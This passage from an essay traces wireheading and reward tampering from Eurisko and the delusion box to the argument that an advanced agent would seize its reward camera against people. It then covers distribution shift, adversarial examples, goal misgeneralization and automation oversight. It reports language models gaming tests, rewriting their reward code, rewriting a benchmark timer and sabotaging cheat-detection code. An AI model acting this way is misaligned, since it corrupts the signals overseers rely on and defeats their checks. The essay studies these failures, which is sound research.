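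With r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. At P = 0.6, the box is worth at least 0.6 and honest work could be worth as much as 0.7, so the argument doesn't yet settle the choice. At P = 0.7, the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest work at most 0.65, so the agent uses the box. An agent that expects 0.9 from honest work needs to be about 91 percent sure of the box. Raising the expected reward for honest work therefore delays the switch, but doesn't prevent it unless the agent expects perfect reward. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the required certainty about the box.

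They tested three other agents the same way. A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It will use the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If that sequence takes three steps and the real goal takes ten, the agent will prefer the box as long as the box's chance of working is above 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to replace its observations of the world with something perfectly predictable.

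The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility for ruling out possible environments. It learns nothing further about the world behind the box from displays it chose itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau concluded that only this agent behaves as designed, and that it may be the best suited to an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

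In the second half of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. An agent that can give itself full reward at every step can then lose that reward only if its code is changed. Ring and Orseau argued that, under simplifying conditions, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. They presented this as an argument about a special case, not a general theorem.

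### Two circles with one conference

Ring and Orseau's paper has six references: two to Hutter, two to their own earlier work, and one each to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ray Solomonoff. All six concern the theory of learning and of universal or self-modifying agents. The paper has no acknowledgements and does not mention danger to people. Ring and Orseau worry that an agent may find shortcuts its designers didn't intend, and they say that making utility functions work properly could take a great deal of effort, but the harm they have in mind is that the agent fails to do its job. The best evidence of this is that they recommend the knowledge-seeking agent without ever asking what a very capable machine would do to people or their property to learn as much as possible.

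The text supports the claim that they had no safety motive, if safety means preventing harm to people, but it doesn't establish that they reached the idea separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed the problem ten years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), under the heading "Wireheading 2". He was writing for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with machines far more intelligent than humans, and he thought the future of humanity was at stake. He also quoted Lenat's account of H59 in full and called a self-modifying system's corruption of its own goals "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". Yudkowsky therefore didn't discover the problem independently of Lenat, but he saw more at stake in it than Lenat had.

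Yudkowsky added his own argument that Lenat's remedy, protected code, would work for a young system but not permanently, because a system that improves itself will eventually need to improve the part that holds its goals. He wanted the ban on changing that part to loosen only as the system became able to foresee a change's effects.

Yudkowsky had also applied the idea to AIXI. According to the discussion site LessWrong, he argued on a mailing list, apparently in January 2005, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not learn what its users were trying to teach it. His argument contains most of the delusion-box argument about the reinforcement-learning agent, but it lacks the mathematics and does not cover the other three agents.

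Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, from the first Artificial General Intelligence conference in 2008, retold the Eurisko story as a warning about what he called counterfeit utility. He came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Ring and Orseau about what advanced agents would do. In his view, a rational agent that understands itself will see that a faked signal does nothing for its actual goals, and will protect its measuring system from corruption. They disagree because Omohundro's agent assigns utility to states of the world and treats the signal as information about them, whereas Ring and Orseau's utility functions take only actions and observations as input.

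The same conference series published Ring and Orseau in August 2011. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), in the same proceedings, starts from the prospect of machines that repeatedly improve themselves and cites both Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Daniel Dewey argued that a very intelligent reinforcement learner would often work against us because its only goal is to maximize reward. He proposed agents that treat the right utility function as unknown and learn it from evidence. His draft was public before the conference, as Tyler (2011) had linked to it in an online discussion group by 25 April.

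No document shows whether Ring and Orseau had read any of this. A researcher interested in AIXI could have come across the idea on mailing lists, at the 2008 conference or in conversation, which would leave no citation. The two groups clearly had contact later, since Orseau wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), about agents that learn to resist being switched off, with Stuart Armstrong, a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The delusion box is therefore weak evidence that outsiders would have found wireheading without the safety community. Eurisko is better evidence, since there was no safety community to learn from in 1983, but Lenat recognized much less.

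The safety community didn't immediately treat the delusion box as a sign of danger either. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Dewey together with Ring and Orseau in a note that sets aside today's reinforcement learners because such an agent does not model itself, can't protect its own hardware, and so may never become superintelligent. This reasoning is fair for the standard AIXI, which has no representation of the machine it runs on. It fits less well with the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, where the agent does preserve its own code.

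### From deluded agents to dangerous ones

Researchers then looked for agents that would not tamper with the channel. Bill Hibbard suggested that an agent should first infer the state of the environment from its observations and then assign utility to that state, so that it would gain nothing by faking the observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* he admits that this requires an accurate model of the world. But he points out that an agent without one will have simpler problems, just as he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

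In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt, Orseau, Hutter and two colleagues separated the true reward of a state from the reward the agent observes there. A sensor fault, a loophole or deliberate tampering can make the two differ. They showed that without further assumptions no learning method can guarantee a good result, because the same observations fit a world where a high reward is real and one where it is false. An agent can do better if it also learns about a state's reward from another source, such as a human who judges that state from outside it, or if it chooses at random among the states with high observed rewards. For example, if 20 states have a true and observed reward of 0.8, and one corrupt state shows 1 but is worth 0, an agent that maximizes observed reward goes to the corrupt state and gets a true reward of 0, while one that picks at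 random from all 21 gets about 0.76 on average.

Everitt, Hutter and others later made "reward tampering" the general name for an agent's interference with the process that produces its reward. They distinguished changing the reward function from feeding it false information, because the two need different remedies. An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function gains nothing by replacing that function, but it could still gain by covering a camera that the function relies on.

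By this time Hutter was working on safety openly. He co-wrote *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" and proposes an agent meant to avoid it. Two years later he, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne made a much stronger claim in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In the paper's thought experiment, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

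Everything the agent has seen so far fits two hypotheses: reward depends on the number the box displays, or on the number the camera records. A capable agent would think of both and find it worth testing which is right, for instance by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The result supports the camera hypothesis, and from then on the agent has reason to control what the camera records. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that it could always make its reward a little more secure by using more energy and materials to guard the camera against interference, including from people. If the agent is capable enough to prevail over people, the result is likely to be catastrophic.

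The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent loses little by running the experiment and that nothing in its design inclines it strongly towards the first hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne say that nearly all of the assumptions are open to dispute or might be avoidable. But the argument's last step is close to Ring and Orseau's 2011 result about survival, in which an agent gives itself full reward and then defends itself. Ring and Orseau also mentioned that a goal-seeking agent might look for safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They did not say that people might be among the threats, and adding that point takes the argument from general to catastrophic recognition. Cohen, Osborne and Hutter, who invented AIXI, added it eleven years later, when safety researchers had long been making similar arguments about other goals.

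### Does a trained agent want reward?

All these proofs and arguments concern agents that choose actions by calculating expected reward. In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner objected that training doesn't usually produce such an agent. In most reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation led to the rewarded action. A robot that gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin may become disposed to put rubbish in bins without ever representing the reward. If it never presses its own reward button during training, no update strengthens button-pressing. It could understand what the button does and still avoid it, as people avoid heroin. *The Wirehead Problem*, another essay on the subject, similarly observes that some people refuse pleasure-inducing drugs while others are easily addicted.

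The rat experiments provide evidence on both sides. None of the rats looked for the current before receiving it. Olds had to shock the first rat in its corner, and the shock brought it back, much as Turner's account would predict. But in Olds's maze experiments, rats that ran for current got faster from day to day even on their first run, before they had received any that day. Their average time for that run fell from over 100 seconds to 12 in four days. Olds took this to mean that the animal ran directly to its goal. A defender of Turner could call it a strong habit, and we can't tell which is right from running times alone.

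One reply to Turner is that some systems do plan by estimating future reward, and his objection does not apply to them. Another is that a learner that explores widely will sometimes tamper by accident, and training will then strengthen the tampering. H59 shows that this takes little foresight. Training on many different tasks may also favour systems that pursue reward as such, because all the tasks have reward in common. Tomasik, whose essay asks whether AIs would wirehead at all, calls his argument speculative and thinks that building such systems may prove it wrong. He adds that specifying a machine's goals would remain extremely hard even if no machine ever wireheaded.

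Experiments on language models now provide some evidence. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access, for the first time, to a copy of the code that computed its reward. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a comparison model without the special training never did so in 100,000. The rate was only about one trial in 700, but no update had rewarded the trained model for editing its reward code. Turner's point about the button does not rule this out, since a learned habit of gaming can extend to new cases, but the result does make it less reassuring that a model never pressed the button in training.

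The evaluation organization METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 cheated on some programming tasks, for example by rewriting the timer meant to measure a program's speed. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. METR was testing o3 rather than training it, so the model gained nothing from a high score. A model that values scores for their own sake would behave this way, as would one with a strong habit of satisfying whatever does the scoring.

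*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports a result closer to textbook wireheading. Two small models graded their own answers, and those grades determined their reward. The grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on loosely defined tasks such as summarizing. The models directly controlled the reward channel, and training taught them to use it, as both Turner and his critics would expect.

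*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it in environments where the cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that no one had rewarded, and in one test it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers repeated the training with an instruction that said cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward scheme was the same in both runs, so reward alone cannot explain what the model learned to do elsewhere.

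## What did statistics and computer security know about failure under changed conditions?

It is hard to predict from a system's performance in training how it will behave elsewhere, even when the system is much simpler than a language model. Anything that learns from data depends on new data resembling the old. Statisticians, operations researchers and economists studied what happens when the two differ, in some cases half a century before *Concrete Problems*. Sims and Ofria treated the failures they encountered as obstacles to other research, but these researchers made such failures the subject of their papers.

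### Rubber, newspapers and loans

In the summer of 1947 George Box, a statistics student, worked in an Imperial Chemical Industries laboratory that flexed samples of rubber and plastic until they broke. The usual tests for comparing materials assumed that measurement errors were independent of one another and followed a bell curve (the normal distribution). Box doubted both assumptions. A sample breaks at its weakest point, so there was no reason for breaking strengths to follow a bell curve, and his plots of past data supported him. Other statisticians had suggested that moderate violations of the assumptions might not matter much. Box (1981) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he kept worrying about such violations and spent much of the following years studying them.

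Box's 1953 paper found that tests comparing the averages of groups stay fairly reliable when errors aren't normally distributed, whereas tests comparing their variances (a measure of how widely values spread) are extremely sensitive to non-normal errors. Some statisticians recommended running a variance test first to check whether it was safe to compare averages. Box compared this to putting out in a rowing boat to see whether the sea was calm enough for an ocean liner. Stigler (2010) dates the statistical use of the word "robust" to this paper. Box wanted a method to respond to the factor under test but ignore other changes "of a magnitude likely to occur in practice" (quoted in MacTutor's *George Edward Pelham Box*).

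Peter Huber turned this into a general theory in 1964. In his model, most measurements come from a normal distribution Φ, but a fraction ε come from some unknown distribution H, so that the whole follows

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

Suppose that 99 percent of readings have a variance of 1, and that the other 1 percent come from a faulty instrument, centre on the same value and have a variance of 100. The overall variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the faulty readings make the sample average about as unreliable as discarding half the data would. Huber looked for the estimate that would do best if the faulty readings were distributed in the most harmful way possible. His estimate treats readings near the middle much as an average does but limits the influence of distant ones. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the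 founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

Herbert Scarf had already planned for the worst case in 1958, in a problem about stock. A newsvendor must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Scarf assumed that the vendor knows the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of daily demand, but nothing else about it. If each unsold paper costs d and each missed sale costs m, the highest possible expected cost of ordering q papers, in the notation of *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023), is

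C(q) = d(q − μ) + (m + d) · [√(σ² + (μ − q)²) + (μ − q)] / 2

Scarf chose the order quantity q that minimizes the highest expected cost possible for a given mean and standard deviation of demand. If daily demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and each unsold paper costs 1 and each missed sale costs 4, the vendor should order 115 papers. The expected cost then cannot exceed 40 a day. It reaches 40 if demand is 90 on four days in five and 140 on the fifth.

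No real newsvendor has such customers, and *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) quotes a complaint that worst cases of this kind are often unrealistic. But the same paper describes experiments by Gallego and Moon in which, over a wide range of costs, Scarf's order lost little profit when demand was in fact normal. In the example above, a vendor who knew that demand was normal would order about 117. Scarf's guarantee depends on the mean and variance staying the same. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) uses the term "distribution shift" for a difference between future and past demand, and the true distribution may then lie outside the set that Scarf allowed for.

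Economists had a related problem with their samples. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it has lent them money, but it wants to predict repayment for everyone who applies. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated the resulting bias as the effect of an omitted variable and showed how to estimate that variable. His method models which cases get into the sample, uses that model to calculate a correction for each case, and includes the correction as an extra variable when predicting the outcome. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, point out that the method may have little power if the same features predict both approval and repayment, because the correction then adds almost no new information.

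In each of these problems, someone draws a conclusion from one distribution and applies it to another. They differ from one another and from distribution shift in machine learning. Box and Huber compared an assumed distribution with the real one, and Heckman compared a sample with the population it came from. Box's insight was general from the start because it concerned a family of widely used statistical tests, not a fault in his own rubber data.

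### One difficulty under many names

Machine learning researchers repeatedly gave the problem new names. Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger wrote about concept drift in 1986, and Hidetoshi Shimodaira about covariate shift in 2000. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list several more terms, including changing environments, contrast mining, fracture points and population drift. They also found that researchers defined covariate shift differently. Most took it to mean that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, but one paper defined it as a change in that relation, and another gave two conflicting definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained that this made the literature hard to search.

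They recommended "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions of inputs x and outcomes y in training and in use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

If a bank starts to receive loan applications from younger people, but people of a given age and income repay as reliably as before, only the distribution of applicants, P(x), has changed. This is covariate shift. If a recession makes the same people less likely to repay, the probability of repayment for a given applicant, P(y|x), has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift, another name for concept drift. When both change at once, they consider the problem impossible to solve with current methods.

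Different names for the same problem are some evidence of separate discovery, since a researcher who knew the earlier work would have less reason to coin a new term. Optimization also has a problem with several names. A decision tuned to an estimated distribution tends to perform worse than expected when the estimate is slightly wrong. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that different communities call this the optimizer's curse, error maximization, optimization bias and overfitting.

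Kuhn and colleagues also report that control engineers, who design systems to stay stable when conditions vary, independently developed ideas like those of robust optimization, which chooses the decision that does best against the worst value of an uncertain quantity. A. L. Soyster proposed robust optimization in 1973, but according to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers neglected it until the late 1990s. A correct and general statement of the problem was therefore in print for about 25 years with little effect. Merton thought a second discoverer could still be useful in this situation.

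### Reweighting the data and preparing for the worst

A small example helps explain the two main remedies. Suppose a diagnostic program makes errors on 5 percent of patients in group A and 30 percent in group B. If 90 percent of the patients belong to group A, the average error is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 percent. At a hospital where the groups are equal in size, the average rises to 17.5 percent, although the program hasn't changed. At a clinic that treats only group B, it is 30 percent, the highest that any mix of the two groups can produce.

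Importance weighting predicts the new average from the old data. Each patient counts in proportion to the ratio p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is the share of patients of type x in the old data and p*(x) is their share in the new setting. The weights work because p₀ cancels:

E*[loss] = Σ p*(x) · loss(x) = Σ p₀(x) · [p*(x)/p₀(x)] · loss(x)

For the hospital with equal groups, each patient in group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, and each in group B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. In an old sample of 1,000 patients, the 45 errors in group A count as 25 and the 30 errors in group B count as 150, for a total of 175 errors per 1,000, or 17.5 percent.

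Shimodaira used the same ratio to weight the data during training. The weights matter if the model is too simple to represent the true relation. Such a model has to be inaccurate somewhere, and the weights move its errors to cases that will be rare under the new conditions. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to represent the true relation would learn it without the weights.

Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. Five more errors among the 100 patients in group B would raise the estimate from 17.5 to 20 percent. The method also assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. If the old data contain nobody from group B, the ratio involves dividing by zero, and no set of weights can show how the program would do on that group.

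To use the weights, someone also has to know p*. Distributionally robust optimization is for cases where nobody does. It considers a set 𝒫 of possible distributions and picks the decision θ whose worst expected loss is smallest:

min over θ of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(θ)] ]

Suppose that 𝒫 contains every mix of groups A and B, and that a second program makes errors on 12 percent of group A and 14 percent of group B. At the original mix, its average error is 12.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the first program, so ordinary training would reject it. Its worst-case error is 14 percent, compared with 30 percent for the first program, so distributionally robust optimization would choose it. The second program has the lower average error once group B makes up more than about 30 percent of patients.

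The answer depends heavily on the choice of set. If 𝒫 contained only mixes with at most 20 percent from group B, the first program would have the better worst case, 10 percent against 12.4 percent. A set built from groups A and B also offers no protection against a group C that nobody thought of. Kuhn and colleagues describe sets that contain every distribution within some distance of the observed data, and that researchers can shrink as they collect more data. They credit Scarf with pioneering the approach and Huber with the term "distributional robustness", so the later field connected these two lines of work.

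### Spam filters and photographs

People can also change conditions on purpose. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list spam among the causes of dataset shift, because spammers alter their messages until they differ from the ones a filter learned from.

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 3, "winner" 2 and "meeting" −2, and the threshold is 1. A message containing "prize" and "winner" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer writes "pr1ze" instead and adds "meeting", the score falls to 0 and the message gets through, and people can still read it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could defeat filters of this kind.

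Much of the work on spam consisted of patches. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, so designers added software that read text from images, and spammers covered the images with noise to make them hard to read. But some researchers had already recognized the general problem. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues made it the central message of their work, questioning whether machine learning was suitable at all where an attacker is present and sorting the possible attacks into those on the training data and those on the finished system.

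Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which do more than add up weights, would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 percent of malicious PDF files past such a classifier. Battista Biggio and colleagues at the University of Cagliari suspected that the attack was too weak. They used the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each input feature would alter the classifier's output, to change inputs step by step towards a wrong answer. This method defeated nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and produced handwritten digits that the classifiers misread. An attacker could even use a substitute model trained on similar data, because inputs that fooled the substitute were likely to fool the target too.

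At about the same time Christian Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find out which features of an image deep neural networks rely on. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture, expecting it to alter the background or the shape of the object. The changes turned out to be almost invisible. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one, f(x) the network's answer and d the distance between two images, their search was

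minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Biggio and colleagues had instead fixed the permitted amount of change and looked for the greatest error:

maximize confidence in a wrong answer subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Both problems use the same quantities but swap the goal and the constraint. This matters in practice because a defence that stops the smallest successful change may fail against a slightly larger one. Biggio and Roli argue that anyone interested in security should test the larger changes, and that researchers who treated minimal change as part of the definition had misunderstood the problem.

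Biggio and Roli call the two papers a parallel discovery from different premises. Biggio has an interest in the matter because he led one of the discoveries, but they also cite a talk in which Ian Goodfellow, from the other team, explained the difference in premises. They are more critical of the research that followed. Researchers posted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years, and a growing number treated 2014 as the year the field began. Some papers reinvented attacks that take repeated gradient steps. Others proposed distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to fool. An attack through a substitute model later defeated it, using an idea the Cagliari group had published in 2013.

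The wasted defence is better evidence than the matching formulas that the two communities had the same problem, because knowledge from one would have saved work in the other. The case is also good evidence that either team was replaceable, since the two found the gradient attack independently within about a year of each other. Yet the security researchers' ten-year head start saved the deep learning researchers little work. Biggio and Roli themselves say that adversarial examples attracted wide attention only after Szegedy's paper, so that paper reached people whom the earlier security research had not.

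### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Concrete Problems* listed distribution shift in 2016 and acknowledged the large earlier literature on it. Safety researchers later singled out goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it with game-playing agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one game, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end.

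According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization requires either a training environment that lacks variety or a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not in use. Reaching the end of the level was such a proxy for getting the coin.

A statistician could fairly call this dataset shift. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could not learn from the data which of the two mattered. The new levels broke that correlation. Langosco and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as a failure to generalize beyond the training distribution, and they found that more varied training data, a standard remedy, could reduce it. They still wrote that no earlier academic work had focused on it.

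AI safety researchers added a distinction between two failures that can earn the same score. In a game where an agent is meant to collect a coin, an agent that falls into a pit and one that runs skillfully past the coin both score nothing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the fall capability misgeneralization and explains why the difference matters. Suppose an agent plans by predicting the effects of its actions and estimating how good those effects are. Better predictions would make it less clumsy in new conditions, but if its estimates of what is good are biased, they would also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result. An improvement that would normally help a system generalize could therefore be useless or harmful.

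This claim is about how the fault changes as systems become more capable, and Box, Scarf, Heckman and the spam researchers made no similar claim. It is a step towards catastrophic recognition, but it needs a further argument that the wrong goal would lead to vast harm. Statistics can represent such harm in principle, because a loss function can assign any number to any outcome. Statisticians who expected a capable agent to do great damage could give that outcome an enormous loss. But they would have to think of the outcome first, and the usual measure in this literature, the share of cases a classifier gets wrong, gives them no reason to do so.

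Evidence from outside games was thin when the idea appeared. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* includes an example about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested that the model might give competent answers to questions about committing crimes because it had learned the wrong goal, not because its reward was at fault. This was a conjecture, and a poorly specified reward could produce the same answers.

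By 2025 researchers had moved on to prevention, and the most precise result resembles distributionally robust optimization. If the coin is at the end in 99 of 100 training levels, an agent that always runs to the end earns an average reward of 0.99, and one that always finds the coin earns 1. Training that stops within 1 percent of the best average could produce either agent. An agent's regret in a level is the best reward anyone could earn there minus the reward the agent earns. In the one level where the coin is elsewhere, the agent that runs to the end has a regret of 1, so minimizing the largest regret rules it out.

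*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this. In the paper's formal setting, approximately maximizing expected reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal, but approximately minimizing the worst expected regret prevents this. In randomly generated grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more resistant to goal misgeneralization than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

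Using regret instead of loss avoids a problem that arises when one level is impossible. Every agent earns nothing on that level, so they all have the same worst-case loss, which can't help to choose between them. Statistical learning had already used minimax regret. In 2007 Rocío Alaiz-Rodríguez, later a co-author of Moreno-Torres, and colleagues published a minimax regret classifier for cases where class frequencies are uncertain. A remedy from the older literature therefore applies to the newer problem, at least in grid worlds, so the two problems are more closely related than the new name suggests.

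The remedy also has the older methods' main weakness, because at least one training level must separate the coin from the end. If none does, both agents have zero regret and the method cannot favor the one that pursues the coin, just as importance weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the data. The designer of a grid world can make sure that such levels exist. For a language model in public use in 2026, the proof offers no comparable assurance, because nobody can list all the situations the model will encounter or all the proxies that coincided with the intended goal in training.

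## Did human factors research foresee the problem of overseeing automation?

If nobody can list in advance every situation a system will encounter, someone has to watch it in use and step in when it goes wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined that job since the Second World War, when the job often meant watching a radar screen. By the early 1980s, computers were running chemical plants and doing much of the flying in airliners, and many operators and pilots who had once done this work by hand now mostly watched.

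In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why having people oversee automation tends to defeat itself. She wrote for control engineers, drawing mainly on industrial plants and partly on flight decks. By an irony she meant a result directly opposite to what one would expect, and her main one was that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be.

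### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for doing them. These duties usually include monitoring the automatic system and either taking over or calling someone more experienced when it fails.

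Taking over from automation requires skill. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill deteriorates without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

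Knowledge of the plant also fades without use, and operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand and now monitored them, and that later generations would never acquire those manual skills. A skilled operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

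Bainbridge thought people could not monitor a system for long when almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators who have seen it work for months won't be checking. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a cooling pipe slowly clogs, a controller might open the valve a little further each day, and the operator would see a normal temperature until the valve could open no further.

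Bainbridge saw a more serious problem when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of checking those decisions. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. (Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had warned in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to intervene.) The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

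In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Automatic systems should fail obviously, and where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and she thought engineers shouldn't build the process if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

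Bainbridge also predicted that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would so rarely have to intervene. She therefore expected better engineering to make part of the problem worse. Nobody in the early cases from evolutionary computation had suggested this about gamed objectives. However, she was thinking of disasters in a particular plant or aircraft.

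### How badly do people monitor?

Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's work for evidence about the limits of attention. Mackworth had studied British military personnel in the 1940s. In his best-known test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps. They had to report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about one double step in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all helped, as did amphetamines in the short term.

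In Bainbridge's summary, nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This claim is stronger than Mackworth's result, since his observers still caught roughly three-quarters of the signals in their second hour. But his signals came minutes apart, and a plant might run for months between failures. The clock test could therefore understate the difficulty of real monitoring.

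Mackworth's observers had no machine to help them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had a computerized aid with people who did not. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on such an aid instead of checking other information. This bias can cause errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not alert them to it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid.

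Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight trials. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Skitka told this group that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map always were. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

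Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 percent) of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3 percent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (about 65 percent) of the six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong.

According to the abstract of the published paper, participants without automation outperformed those with it. The NASA report shows that this depends on which events one counts. The automated aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, and on those, students with the aid averaged 83 correct responses, compared with 72 for students without it. Across all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

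For oversight, the more important comparison is between the students and a program that simply carried out the aid's instructions. The program would have got 88 of the 100 events right. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 failures, but got about five events wrong that the aid had got right. Adding a person therefore improved the total by less than one event in 100. The person would still be worth having if the corrected failures were engine fires and the new mistakes were late radio calls, but the experiment counted them all equally.

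Evidence from pilots is important because students in a simplified simulator might be unusually careless. Aviation Today (2000), a trade publication, described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots that there were five other indicators of a fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. They then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not justify doing so. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as beginners, especially when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

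### Do the monitors lose their skill?

There is less evidence for skill loss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. Late in 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived.

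Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The estimated fall was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

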